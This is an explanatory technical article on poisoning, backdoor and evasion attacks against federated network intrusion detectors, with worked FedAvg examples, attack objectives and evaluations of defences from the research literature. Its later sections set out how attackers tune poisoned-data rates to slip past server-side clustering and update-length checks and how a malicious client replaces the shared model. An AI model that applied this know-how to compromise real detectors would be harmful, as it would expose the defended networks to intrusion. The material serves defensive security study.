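# Backdoor and evasion attacks on federated intrusion detection systems

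## How a federated intrusion detector works and who can attack it

An intrusion detection system (IDS) is software that monitors network traffic and raises an alarm when it detects signs of an attack. Older systems match traffic against signatures, which are patterns analysts have written for known attacks. Many newer ones use a model trained on recorded traffic. In a federated intrusion detector, many sites train such a model together without sharing their traffic. Each site (a home gateway, a company, a factory) trains on its own records and sends only model parameters to a server, which combines the parameters it receives.

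An attacker can make such a detector miss an attack by planting a backdoor during training or by evasion. A backdoored detector passes chosen attack traffic as benign when the traffic contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, and works normally otherwise. In evasion, the attacker leaves the model alone and alters the attack until the detector misclassifies it. Both differ from accuracy-lowering poisoning, in which someone corrupts training data or model updates to make the detector worse in general. An operator has a fair chance of noticing a general decline, but a backdoored detector looks fine on ordinary tests. This is the usual argument that backdoors and evasion are harder to defend against. How far it holds depends on what the model computes and on which part of the system the attacker controls.

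### From packets to a verdict

A single packet rarely reveals much, so most research systems summarise each network conversation as a flow, one record with features such as duration, packet count and byte count. In a scan, for example, a machine tries every port on its neighbours to find an open one. Each attempt leaves a flow with one or two packets, almost no bytes and a duration near zero, and hundreds of those in a minute look nothing like web browsing. CICIDS2017, one of the most popular research datasets, has 84 features per record. The model classifies each flow from its features.

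What the verdict means depends on how the model learned. A supervised classifier trains on flows labelled "benign", "scan" or "flood", for example, and picks the label that best fits a new flow. Gourceyraud (2025), in *Federated Intrusion Detection System Based on Unsupervised Machine Learning*, points out that an organisation's everyday traffic is too vast to label entirely. An anomaly detector avoids this problem by learning only what normal traffic looks like and flagging whatever departs from it. Many use an autoencoder, a network that compresses a record and then tries to rebuild it. An autoencoder rebuilds strange traffic much less accurately than familiar traffic, so the detector treats a large rebuilding error as a sign of attack. Liu, Tayeen and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI and Federated Learning for Intrusion Detection Systems*, explain that anomaly detectors can catch attacks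 nobody has seen before but may raise more false alarms when benign behaviour changes. These detectors also depend on clean training traffic, because they learn to treat anything in the training data as normal.

Nguyen, Marchal and colleagues (2018) built DÏoT to detect smart plugs, cameras and other household devices that malware has taken over. To their knowledge, it was the first federated system for anomaly-based intrusion detection. It analyzes packets rather than flows, and records seven properties of each packet: direction, local port type, remote port type, length, TCP flags, protocol and the time since the previous packet. Each combination of these properties has its own symbol, so a device's traffic becomes a sequence of symbols. A small neural network for sequences (a gated recurrent unit network, or GRU) then estimates the probability of each symbol given the 20 before it. A packet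 with a probability below 0.01 counts as anomalous, and the system raises an alarm when more than half of the packets in a window of 250 are anomalous.

The researchers infected five devices with Mirai, the best-known malware of this kind. DÏoT flagged 95.6% of the windows of attack traffic overall and raised no false alarms during a week in which people used 14 devices in their homes. It flagged every window of scanning and 89% of the windows of flooding, but only a third of the windows from infected devices that were waiting for commands and sent about one packet every twenty seconds. An attacker who sends little traffic is therefore much more likely to evade detection.

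### One round of training

DÏoT has a Security Gateway in each home and one IoT Security Service, which a large vendor might run. The gateway is the router that the devices connect through. It records their traffic, identifies each device's type and detects intrusions. The service is the federation's server and stores a separate model for each device type. A smart plug only does a few things, so a model of that plug alone can be strict without raising false alarms. In a test, a single model for all devices raised the detection rate slightly, to 97.2%, but it also raised the false-alarm rate from zero to 0.67%, or about eight alarms a day in the experimental set-up.

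A training round goes like this:

1. A gateway that has a certain type of plug in its network asks the service for that plug's model.
2. The service sends the current version, which is random at the very start.
3. The gateway trains this version further on its own recordings.
4. It sends the changed model back, and keeps the recordings.
5. The service combines the versions from all gateways into a new global model.
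6. The service sends the new model out, and the gateways use it for detection.

Then the round repeats. Busnel and Lavaur's *Federated Learning and Network Security* describes essentially the same loop for companies and adds that the server may pick only some of the clients for each round.

Step 5 is where most of the security questions arise. DÏoT uses FedAvg, the standard rule, and so does nearly everyone else: Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, list fourteen platforms from industry and academia, and all fourteen support it. FedAvg is an average of the client models, weighted by how much data each client has:

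$$G = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{s_i}{s}\, W_i, \qquad s = \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i$$

Here $W_i$ is the set of parameters of client $i$ after local training, $s_i$ is its number of training samples, and $G$ is the new global model. A real model has thousands or millions of parameters, but the rule treats each one separately, so an example needs only one. Suppose its global value was 0.30 at the start of the round and three clients trained from there.

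| Client | Samples | Weight | Value after local training | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6,000 | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| B | 3,000 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| C | 1,000 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| New global value | | | | **0.37** |

Chen and colleagues write the same rule in terms of updates, the changes each client made. The updates are −0.10, +0.20 and +0.70. Their weighted sum is +0.07, and 0.30 + 0.07 gives 0.37 again. Client C made by far the largest change, but only a tenth of it reached the shared model. This weighting protects the federation a little against clients with little data. But the formula doesn't limit the size of the change a client may send, and in the plain scheme the server accepts each client's own report of how much data it has.

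### Why sites federate, and how many really do

Privacy law is one reason network logs are hard to pool, since they reveal who in an organisation communicates with whom. *ENTENTE* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites Europe's General Data Protection Regulation and Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act as obstacles. Commercial products are already affected. Palo Alto Networks tells customers under data-residency rules to keep firewall logs in a compliant cloud region, and Microsoft keeps data from its Defender security product in regional centres. Product representatives confirmed to the researchers that nobody can centralise such data across regions.

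The other reason is that a single site may not have recorded enough data. In an example from Xu and colleagues, an intruder takes over one machine, downloads a tool and moves on to other machines. If these belong to different organisations, each organisation records only part of the attack. A site can also have too little ordinary traffic. For one pair of smart plugs, DÏoT needed almost 25 hours of recordings before false alarms disappeared, and Nguyen and colleagues estimate that ten gateways training together would need 2.5 hours each.

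There is little published evidence from real federations. DÏoT used recordings from real homes but simulated the federation by dividing the recordings among 5, 9 or 15 simulated gateways. Detection fell only from 95.6% with central training to 94.1% with 15 gateways. Xu and colleagues also simulate the clients, using large collections of real logs. *Balancing the trilemma* (Pinto, Donoso and Gutierrez, 2026) reviewed federated anomaly detection for industrial and other physical systems and found little validation on physical testbeds or in large, long-term deployments. It names a pilot at the bank CaixaBank as an exception.

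Some hardware testbeds exist. In *In-network Attack Detection with Federated Deep Learning in IoT Networks*, Chaudhary and Rajasegarar (2026) trained a federated autoencoder on traffic from a network of Raspberry Pi computers that they built and attacked themselves. *Toward Realistic Privacy Risk in FL-Enabled OT Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) describes a smart-grid testbed, still under construction, that uses real industrial protocols but takes its energy data from existing datasets. Neither testbed is a live network that an operator defends with a federated model.

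Almost every number on attacks and defences comes from a simulation, and it is unclear which way this biases the results. Chen and colleagues find that idealised experiments often overstate the danger of poisoning. But eleven of the fourteen platforms they list include no protection against it, so an operator who installed one of them would probably be running plain FedAvg.

### When sites record different traffic

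Suppose a hosting company and a chain of clinics train a supervised detector together. Strangers scan the company's public servers all day, so scans make up most of its flows. The clinics sit behind a strict firewall and record almost no attacks. Training at the clinics pushes the model to label almost every flow benign, while training at the hosting company pushes it to flag short flows with few bytes. If the clinics have five times as much data, FedAvg gives their version five times the weight, and the shared model tends not to label flows as scans.

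Client data that differ in distribution like this are called non-IID, because they break the assumption that data are "independent and identically distributed". Non-IID data can do serious damage to a detector that some metrics don't show. Villegas-Ch (2026), in *Structural impact of non-IID heterogeneity on federated behavioral anomaly detection*, trained a detector for industrial and medical devices both centrally and with FedAvg. Recall, the share of attacks that the detector catches, fell from 0.993 with central training to 0.530 with FedAvg, and to 0.290 on the medical devices. Yet the federated model scored 0.995 on AUC-ROC, which measures how reliably a model scores attacks higher than benign traffic, where 1 is perfect. This could happen if the model still ranked traffic correctly but gave many attacks scores too low to cross the alarm threshold. Nobody had attacked this federation,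 so a defender can't assume from a collapse in recall that a model has been poisoned.

Experimenters usually produce non-IID data by splitting one dataset. They draw each client's share of every traffic class from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter α sets how uneven the shares are. A large α makes the clients similar, while an α of 0.1 may leave a few clients with nearly all the scans. This method is convenient, but real sites differ in more than their mix of attacks. In *Federated Deep Learning for Intrusion Detection in IoT Networks*, Belarbi, Mavromatis and colleagues (2023) criticized most federated IDS studies for assuming unrealistic distributions, and instead treated each IP address in their dataset as a client. Better data is still scarce, and only one of the eleven datasets in the survey by Liu and colleagues, FLNET2023, supports federated evaluation.

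Differences between honest sites also help an attacker hide. The hosting company's update will look unusual next to the clinics', and a server that rejects unusual updates might exclude the only client whose training data includes scans.

### Four positions for an attacker

Busnel and Lavaur cite a scheme that classifies attacks by when they occur (training or detection), their objective, the component the attacker corrupts and how often the attacker acts. The attacker's position in the system determines most of these properties.

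| Position | Can read | Can change | Main options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider sending traffic | Replies from the target, perhaps a hint that something blocked the traffic | Its own traffic | Evasion |
| Compromised device behind an honest client | Its own traffic and what it overhears locally | Traffic that the client records and trains on | Evasion, poisoning through data |
| Malicious client | The global model in every round it joins, its own data | Its data, labels and model update | Evasion with full knowledge of the model, any kind of poisoning |
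| Server | The global model and, normally, every client's update | The combining step and the model that clients receive | Everything, including inference about clients' data |

A compromised device can poison the model even when every participant in the federation behaves correctly. An infected camera sends some extra traffic, its gateway records it, and the next training round includes it. In a supervised federation, the attacker still needs that traffic to be labeled benign, but an anomaly detector like DÏoT uses no labels, so the attacker can skip this step. Nguyen and colleagues assumed that devices are clean when they leave the factory, and they acknowledged that this covers the first training but not later retraining. In 2020, members of the same group used compromised devices to plant a backdoor in DÏoT.

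DÏoT's designers also assumed that nobody has compromised the gateway, but conceded that its owner has physical access and could do so. An owner who did so would be a malicious client, able to compute its update however it likes. Chen and colleagues argue that such a client realistically knows only the global model and its own data, and that attacks which need the honest clients' updates as input are impractical.

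The attacker's opportunities may be limited too. If the server picks 10 of 100 clients at random each round, an attacker must control 71 of the 100 to have a 99% chance of getting at least four of its own picked. The probability that a single client is picked five rounds in a row is 0.001%. Many published attacks nevertheless assume that the attacker can take part whenever it likes. These limits apply to cross-device federations, where thousands of small devices take turns. In a cross-silo federation, a handful of organisations train together and normally all join every round, so a malicious member can normally take part in every round. Federated intrusion detection for companies is mostly cross-silo.

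Xu and colleagues assume that the server is "honest-but-curious", meaning that it combines updates correctly but may try to learn about clients' data from them. Secure aggregation would use cryptography to hide the individual updates from the server and reveal only the combined one. A malicious server could send clients any model, and no method of combining updates protects against that.

### Counting what gets through

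Evaluations need one measure of how well the detector works in general and another of how well the attack works. The table below gives invented results for a detector with three classes. Each row is the true class of the flows, and each column is the class the detector assigned.

| True class | Classified as benign | Classified as flood | Classified as password guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (9,000) | 8,940 | 40 | 20 |
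| Flood (900) | 30 | 870 | 0 |
| Password guessing (100) | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| *Flood with trigger (200), tested separately* | *190* | *10* | *0* |

Excluding the last row, 9,850 of the detector's 10,000 verdicts are correct, an accuracy of 98.5%, even though it misses most password guessing. Macro-F1 shows this weakness more clearly because it gives rare and common classes equal weight. For each class, precision is the share of the detector's verdicts for that class that are correct, recall is the share of the class that it finds, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Password guessing has a precision of 40/60 and a recall of 40/100, so its F1 is 0.50. F1 is 0.99 for benign traffic and 0.96 for floods. Macro-F1 is the average of the three, 0.82.

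The last row gives the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered or altered attack samples that the detector classifies as benign. Here it is 190 of 200, or 95%. The first three rows contain no triggers, so even a backdoor that always works can leave accuracy and macro-F1 unchanged.

An ASR also needs a baseline. Only 3% of ordinary floods pass this detector, so an ASR of 95% is a real effect. But 60% of password guessing passes anyway, so an ASR of 60% on that class would mean the attack had achieved nothing. An ASR from a single training round can also mislead, since a backdoor may be strong in one round and gone a few rounds later. Chen and colleagues therefore want experimenters to report the ASR's stability over time and how much the attack reduces ordinary performance, along with the ASR from the final round.

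## Poisoning that lowers overall accuracy

Poisoning means attacking a model while it trains. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides it into four types. Availability poisoning makes a model worse on all inputs. Targeted poisoning changes its predictions on a small number of chosen samples. Backdoor poisoning makes it misclassify any input that contains a trigger. The fourth type, model poisoning, is a method that can produce any of these three results. The attacker changes the model's parameters directly, which in a federation means sending a malicious update. The alternative method is data poisoning, in which the attacker adds or alters training samples.

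Accuracy-lowering poisoning is NIST's availability poisoning. NIST counts backdoors as poisoning too, so the comparison from here on is between two kinds of poisoning, and the word "poisoning" alone doesn't tell them apart. The difference is in what the attacker wants. Write $D$ for ordinary traffic with its true labels, $G$ for the global model at the end of training, and $\ell$ for the loss, a penalty that grows as the model's verdicts get worse. Someone who wants to lower accuracy tries to make the average penalty as large as possible:

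$$\max \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,\big[\ell(G(x),\,y)\big]$$

An attacker planting a backdoor wants to change only how the system classifies traffic containing the trigger, and wants the overall error rate to stay the same because a rise could expose the attack.

The first known poisoning attack, from 2006, was an availability attack on network security software. It fed misleading traffic flows to Polygraph, a program that generated signatures for computer worms, so that it learned useless ones. Vassilev and colleagues write that an operator can usually detect availability poisoning because it greatly lowers standard metrics such as precision and recall. But someone has to know how well the model should have performed. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) think such an attack can go unnoticed for a long time. A loss of two or three points of accuracy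 could easily pass for the effect of non-IID data.

### Flipped labels, reversed updates and scaled updates

The simplest method is random label flipping, in which a malicious client changes the labels of a random part of its data and then trains normally. If 40% of its flows now have the wrong label, with floods marked benign and benign flows marked as floods, most floods still have the right label. A model that follows the majority will still flag them, but with less confidence, so random flipping may require a large share of bad samples to do much harm. The attacker can also choose the labels more carefully. *Adapt-LFA* uses gradient-based optimisation to pick the flips that cause the most classification errors.

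A client that controls its own update can poison the model without changing its data. In sign flipping, it trains honestly and then reverses every change before sending the update. In the earlier FedAvg example, the shared parameter stood at 0.30 and client B, with a weight of 0.3, sent an update of +0.20. If B sends −0.20 instead, the weighted sum drops from +0.07 to −0.05, and the new global value is 0.25 rather than 0.37. That is a modest effect for a client with nearly a third of the data. If B also scales the reversed update by ten, it sends −2.0. B's update then almost entirely determines the sum, which becomes −0.59, and the global value falls to −0.29.

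A server can look for these attacks in two places. It can run each client's model on labelled traffic of its own and compute a validation score, or it can examine the updates geometrically. An update with a million parameters is an arrow in a space with a million dimensions, and has a length (its norm) and a direction. Cosine similarity measures how far two updates $u$ and $v$ agree in direction:

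$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 at a right angle and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

| Attack | Validation score of the client's model | Length of the update | Direction of the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random label flipping | Falls, but slowly while few labels are wrong | Often ordinary | Drifts away from honest updates |
| Sign flipping | Usually falls, since the client undoes what it learned | Unchanged | Exactly reversed |
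| Scaling an honest update | Can fall if the model overshoots | Multiplied by the scaling factor | Unchanged |

The server can easily limit scaling by shortening any update above a fixed length. Label flipping is harder to detect. *AntiFLipper* (2025), which describes a defence against label flipping, notes that the attack can produce updates of ordinary size. Shejwalkar and colleagues observe that flipping more data leads to a larger loss and a longer update, but the attacker controls how much data is flipped. In their experiments, they reduced the amount until the update passed the server's check, which also reduced the damage.

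### When only one class gets worse

Suppose a malicious client relabels all its password-guessing flows as benign and leaves its other labels unchanged. This attack has no trigger, and it targets one class of traffic rather than lowering accuracy generally. Vassilev and colleagues cite a similar real-world incident at VirusTotal, a service that shares and classifies malware samples, in which someone submitted many near-copies of one ransomware family so that the service would misclassify that family.

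The invented detector from the previous section caught 40 of 100 password-guessing flows among 10,000 ordinary ones. If such a flip made it miss those 40 as well and nothing else changed, accuracy would fall from 98.5% to 98.1%, which few people would notice. Macro-F1 would fall from 0.82 to 0.65, and recall for password guessing from 40% to zero.

Sources disagree on whether this attack is targeted poisoning or an availability attack. Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2022), in *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning*, call flips from one class to another targeted poisoning. The nearest match in NIST's taxonomy is "subpopulation poisoning", a type of targeted poisoning that affects a group of similar samples. But the taxonomy's availability category includes an attack on detectors for industrial control systems, in which the attacker imitates the signals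 of corrupted sensors during retraining so that the detector later misses real attacks. Shejwalkar and colleagues say that an attack on one class can serve either purpose, depending on how the attacker uses it.

I'd rather not settle this by name, and a defender doesn't need to.

A defender can test the detector on ordinary labelled traffic, one class at a time. Accuracy-lowering poisoning reduces the scores of many classes, a single-class label flip severely lowers the score of one, and a backdoor leaves them all unchanged. The single-class flip gives the attacker much of what a backdoor would, but ordinary test traffic can reveal it. However, the defender needs labelled examples of the attack class whose labels were flipped, and low recall can also come from non-IID data, as in Villegas-Ch's experiment.

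### Label flipping in intrusion detectors

Lavaur, Busnel and Autrel found in *Systematic Analysis of Label-flipping Attacks against Federated Learning* (2024) that label flipping can still do significant damage to federated detectors, especially when the attacker targets particular classes. In a follow-up, *Investigating the Impact of Label-flipping Attacks against Federated Learning* (2025), they found that the effects ranged from severe to highly mitigated, depending on the dataset and the hyperparameters (training settings chosen by the designers). They also found the attacks difficult to mitigate when clients have different data. One experiment on one dataset is therefore weak evidence of how much harm label flipping does in general.

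Sameera, Vinod and colleagues (2025), in *WeiDetect*, tested a defence based on validation scores. They simulated 20 clients, three of them malicious, and split the data with a Dirichlet α of 0.4. In each round the server computes the F1 score of every client's model on its own reference data. It then fits a Weibull distribution, a flexible curve often used to model failures, to these scores. For a client with score $V$, the fitted curve gives

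$$F(V)=1-e^{-(V/\lambda)^{\beta}}$$

where $\lambda$ and $\beta$ set the curve's scale and shape. The server keeps a fixed number of clients with the highest $F$ and averages their models. But $F$ always rises with $V$, so the clients with the highest $F$ are simply those with the highest F1 scores. As the selection rule stands, the Weibull curve can't change which clients the server keeps, and the validation scores do all the work.

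In one test, the malicious clients relabeled some samples of one class as the class the model already confused it with most often. The table compares WeiDetect with four other aggregation rules meant to limit malicious clients. It gives the global model's F1 score in percent when the attackers relabeled 10% and 50% of the samples. Without an attack, FedAvg scored 94.2 on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and 89.8 on CIC-Darknet2020.

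| Combining rule | IDS2018, 10% flipped | IDS2018, 50% flipped | Darknet2020, 10% flipped | Darknet2020, 50% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 93.5 | 93.3 | 88.9 | 76.3 |
| Median | 92.7 | 92.5 | 83.3 | 72.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 89.4 | 86.8 | 84.7 | 73.0 |
| FLAME | 95.2 | 94.2 | 88.8 | 72.5 |
| WeiDetect | 95.9 | 94.3 | 89.2 | 88.7 |

With Krum on IDS2018, overall F1 barely changed between 10% and 50% flipping, but recall for the attacked class fell from about 86% to about 14%. A macro-F1 over eight classes would have dropped several points, so the reported F1 probably gives larger classes more weight. On Darknet2020 with half the samples flipped, recall for the attacked class was about 73% with WeiDetect and zero with every other rule.

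Small differences in the table mean little. On IDS2018, WeiDetect scored higher under attack than plain FedAvg did with no attack, perhaps because WeiDetect also drops weak models from honest clients or because of chance. The comparison does not include FedAvg under label flipping, the case most operators would care about.

The datasets limit the results more seriously. All eight IDS2018 classes in the experiment are attacks, so the model learned to tell attacks from each other without any benign traffic. Darknet2020 sorts traffic by whether it passes through Tor or a VPN. The experiments show that three clients in twenty can nearly erase a class, but they didn't measure how many attacks would pass as benign.

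Sameera and colleagues also had attackers alter the features of training samples instead of the labels. On Darknet2020, altering 10% of the samples cut recall for the attacked class from 76.1% to 3.6% under FedAvg, while WeiDetect kept it at 74.6%. WeiDetect depends on good reference data. On IDS2018, it needed at least 90% of its reference set to identify malicious models effectively. That set contains only samples that a model had classified correctly with over 90% confidence, and these easy samples may not reveal that a model has become worse at detecting subtler attacks.

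### The attacker's own accuracy as a signal

A client that trains on false labels damages its own model first. In *BRFID*, Muallem, Kausar and colleagues (2026) propose detecting such clients by this damage. They simulated three clients with traffic from CICIDS2017, gave each a different mix of attacks, and had one client flip its labels. Each client trained a random forest of 100 decision trees that vote on each flow. The server pooled all 300 trees and had them vote together, instead of averaging parameters as FedAvg does.

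| Share of the attacker's labels flipped | Accuracy of the shared model | Accuracy of the attacker's model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.96% | 99.96% |
| 20% | 99.94% | 99.82% |
| 40% | 99.94% | 97.65% |
| 60% | 99.96% | 84.33% |

The shared model hardly changed because 200 honest trees outvoted the attacker's 100. Muallem and colleagues attribute this protection to the voting and expect FedAvg to suffer measurable damage. They argue that a server with a labelled test set could use the signal in the right-hand column to flag the attacker once it had flipped 40% of its labels. At 20%, the attacker lost only 0.14 points, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation, and the experiment ran only once.

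The 84% accuracy with 60% of labels flipped is puzzling. If the flips were random, most labels would be wrong, and a two-class model should learn roughly the reverse of the truth and score far below 50%. A score of 84% would make more sense if the client had mainly relabelled attacks as benign. About 80% of CICIDS2017 is benign, so a detector that never raised an alarm would score about 80% on a test set with the same mix. The attacker's model may have been missing most attacks, in which case the server could have spotted the problem much more easily from recall than from accuracy.

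Honest clients can also get low scores, like the clinics in the earlier example, whose model would do badly on a test set full of scans. *AntiFLipper* tries to correct for this by comparing the accuracy a client reports with the accuracy expected from its mix of labels. With 40% of clients flipping all their labels on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it flagged every attacker and no honest clients. Mean accuracy was 72.0%, against 69.2% for the best competing defence. The client data in this test were only moderately uneven, and detection remains limited when the data are severely uneven and attackers falsify their reports.

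*Dependable federated learning for IoT intrusion detection* (2023) also scores clients, groups them by similarity and looks for outliers. This raised accuracy under label flipping from 84.3% to 97.1% on the CICIDS2017 network traffic dataset. But Muallem and colleagues note that the method assumes similar data at every client, so the experiment did not test the hardest part of the problem, which is handling clients whose data differ.

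### Large federations and small ones

For several years, researchers routinely tested attacks in which a quarter of all clients were malicious. In 2021, Shejwalkar and colleagues objected that this was unrealistic for large federations. Google's Gboard keyboard had about a billion installations, so an attacker would have needed to control 250 million phones. The team tested much smaller shares of malicious clients against plain averaging, using datasets of handwritten characters (FEMNIST), photographs (CIFAR-10) and shopping records (Purchase).

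| Dataset | Accuracy without attack | Data poisoning by 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning by 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

They concluded that even plain averaging is highly robust. That seems fair for data poisoning, but it is generous for model poisoning, since attacks by one client in ten thousand lowered accuracy on FEMNIST by ten points. Simple defences made a large difference. With robust combining rules, attacks by 1% of clients lowered accuracy by less than one point in most settings, and limiting the length of updates protected as well as more elaborate rules. Capping how much data each client may contribute also worked well against data poisoning, because it limits the weight an attacker can gain from a large dataset with flipped labels.

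These percentages don't carry over to a federation of companies, where one malicious member out of three makes up 33% of the federation and three out of twenty make up 15%. Shejwalkar and colleagues considered federations of up to a hundred organisations and found data poisoning completely ineffective there, even against plain averaging. They also thought model poisoning unlikely, because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software.

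That second argument is weaker for intrusion detection. Organisations join such a federation because they expect intruders, and Muallem and colleagues point out that its members will include compromised machines and sometimes corrupt administrators. An intruder who controls a member's training system isn't bound by the member's contract. The first finding is about overall accuracy, so it doesn't contradict Sameera and colleagues, whose three malicious clients nearly erased a single class.

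*Federated Learning Under Attack* (2025) found a similar difference between two attacks in experiments on computer network data. Label flipping barely affected the server's accuracy because the server could detect it easily. Feature poisoning, which alters the traffic's features, achieved high attack success rates while the model's accuracy stayed high.

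## How a backdoor enters the shared detector

An attacker who plants a backdoor wants the shared detector to classify ordinary traffic correctly and to pass the attacker's own traffic as benign. Both goals fit into one training objective. As before, $D$ is ordinary traffic with its true labels, $G$ is the global model and $\ell$ is the loss. Let $A$ be the attack flows that the attacker wants to get through, and let $T$ be the change that adds the trigger to a flow. The attacker wants the model that solves

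$$\min_{G} \;\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,\big[\ell(G(x),\,y)\big] \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim A}\,\big[\ell(G(T(x)),\,\text{benign})\big]$$

A survey by Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, gives essentially this objective for classifiers of any kind.

Honest clients and the backdoor attacker both try to minimise the first term, so honest training helps the attacker reduce it. An attacker who wants to lower accuracy tries to increase that term, and so works against every honest client in every round. The backdoor attacker conflicts with honest clients only over the second term, and mainly where triggered attack flows look like the ordinary attack flows that those clients label correctly.

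$T$ may also leave the flow unchanged, in which case the attack traffic is its own trigger. This form of the attack naturally suits an anomaly detector like DÏoT, which learns without labels to predict a device's next packet. The attacker only needs the model to predict the attack's packets well.

An attacker can get the second term into training by infecting a device, controlling a client's training data or altering a client's update. Infecting a device requires the least capability, and altering the update requires the most.

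### An infected device behind an honest gateway

Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based IoT Intrusion Detection System*, attacked DÏoT without compromising any gateways. Infected devices mixed a little attack traffic into their normal traffic, and the honest gateways trained on both. The researchers consider this more practical than taking over gateways, which have stronger security. They assumed an attacker who knows exactly how DÏoT works but controls only devices, in fewer than half of the homes.

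The benign traffic came from 46 devices, 18 in a smart home and 28 in an office. The attack traffic was the Mirai traffic from the original DÏoT test and covered 13 types of activity. The team split the recordings for each device type among simulated gateways, giving each gateway about 3,000 packets. They then varied both the share of gateways with an infected device and the poisoned data rate, which is the ratio of malicious to benign traffic in a gateway's training data.

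The attacker must limit the amount of malicious traffic, because the gateway already runs a detector and would exclude traffic it flags. To find the limit, the researchers added more and more malicious packets to 7,688 windows of traffic from five device types. On average, the detector flagged a window once the poisoned data rate reached 36.7%.

The main experiment used 100 gateways and one device type, a Netatmo weather station. With infected devices behind 20% of the gateways and a poisoned data rate of 35%, the attack success rate was 100%. The attack could also reach 100% at every other tested share of affected gateways above 5%, but not at 5% or below.

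That lower limit applies to the share of infected devices among homes that own a given device type, because DÏoT trains a separate model for each type. Malware that exploits a flaw in one camera model could infect a large part of that group while affecting few of a vendor's many thousands of customers.

The results are weaker evidence that the poisoned detector behaves normally on ordinary traffic, which is the attacker's other goal. Nguyen and colleagues report a main-task accuracy of 100% in all these attacks, but they define it as the share of benign traffic that the detector passes as benign. A detector that never raised an alarm would score 100% on this measure and have an ASR of 100%. The experiment therefore shows that Mirai traffic got through, but not whether the poisoned detector still caught other attacks. This backdoor also has no secret trigger, so an operator who replayed recorded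 Mirai traffic would discover it.

### Why more poison is easier to detect

Suppose a fraction $p$ of a client's training data is poisoned. Let $h$ be the update that the client would send after training on clean data alone, and $a$ the update it would send after training on poisoned data alone. Training on the mixture gives roughly

$$u \approx (1-p)\,h + p\,a, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \|u-h\| \approx p\,\|a-h\|$$

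This is only an approximation, because real training takes many small steps, but it shows the attacker's trade-off. Doubling the share of poisoned data roughly doubles both how strongly the update reinforces the backdoor and how far the update is from an honest one.

In *Hammer and Anvil*, Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) base a theory of backdoors on this distance, which they call δ. A server that compares updates is more likely to notice a large δ, but a small δ makes the backdoor weaker and easier for a server with some clean data to remove by training the model a little further. An attacker facing only one of these defences can choose a δ that gets past it.

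Nguyen and colleagues tested on DÏoT how much poisoned data an attacker can use before the server detects the attack by comparing client models. They gave 25 of 100 gateways an infected device. The server measured the distances between all client models, sorted the models into two groups with k-means clustering, and discarded the smaller group. At a poisoned data rate of 20%, the poisoned models were about as far from honest models as honest models were from each other, and the ASR reached 100% after three rounds. At 30%, the clustering isolated the poisoned models and the server discarded them. The researchers conclude that an attacker can succeed undetected with a rate above 10% and up to 20%. The server's check was stricter than the gateway's, which tolerated almost 37%.

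They also tested a server that shortens long updates and adds random noise to the average. They based the maximum length on honest clients' updates. Moderately poisoned updates are about as long as honest ones, so the limit probably shortened them very little. Even with the most noise they tried, the ASR reached 100% after four rounds at poisoned data rates of 20% or more. The noise also harmed the detector, which passed only 94.2% of benign traffic and so had a false-alarm rate of 5.8%. In the original DÏoT test, a false-alarm rate of 0.67% meant about eight alarms a day. If the two rates are comparable, 5.8% would mean about seventy alarms a day.

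### A client that poisons its own data

In a supervised federation, the attack traffic also needs a benign label. An infected device can't supply that label, but a malicious client can take some attack flows, add the trigger, label them benign and mix them into its ordinary training data.

The client keeps normal floods with the correct label, so that only the trigger separates them from the triggered floods labeled "benign". Without these normal floods, its model might learn that all floods are benign. That would amount to the single-class label flip from the previous section, which ordinary test traffic can reveal.

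A malicious client can try to plant a backdoor by training on poisoned data, which Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) call the "naive approach" in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*. They found that averaging cancels most of one client's contribution and that the shared model soon forgets the rest. In their experiments, poisoned data from one client in a single round failed to plant a backdoor.

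Poisoning over many rounds works better. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for comparing attacks and defences under the same conditions. One test used image classification on CIFAR-10, with a fixed pattern of pixels as the trigger. Of the 100 clients, 10 were malicious, and the server picked ten clients at random each round, so on average one malicious client took part. With plain FedAvg, the attack success rate averaged 58.2% over the last 30 of 300 attack rounds. A malicious company in a cross-silo federation wouldn't depend on random selection, because all the companies typically take part in every round.

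A client can also lie about how much data it has. In the FedAvg example from the first section, client C had 1,000 of the 10,000 samples and a weight of 0.1. If C reported 81,000 samples, its weight would rise to 0.9. Nguyen and colleagues warn about this weakness in their 2023 survey. Dao and colleagues avoid it by giving every client the same weight, but C would then have a third of the influence without lying.

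### A client that replaces the model

A malicious client can get much more out of a single round by altering its update. Take ten clients with equal amounts of data that all take part. $G_t$ is the global model at the start of the round and $u_i$ is the update from client $i$. FedAvg gives

$$G_{t+1} = G_t + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} u_i$$

Client 10 is malicious and has trained a backdoored model $X$. If it follows the rules, it sends the difference $X-G_t$, and the result is

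$$G_{t+1} = G_t + \frac{1}{10}\,(X-G_t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{9} u_i$$

Averaging dilutes a backdoor because the attacker moves the global model only a tenth of the way towards $X$, and the nine honest clients may move it in another direction.

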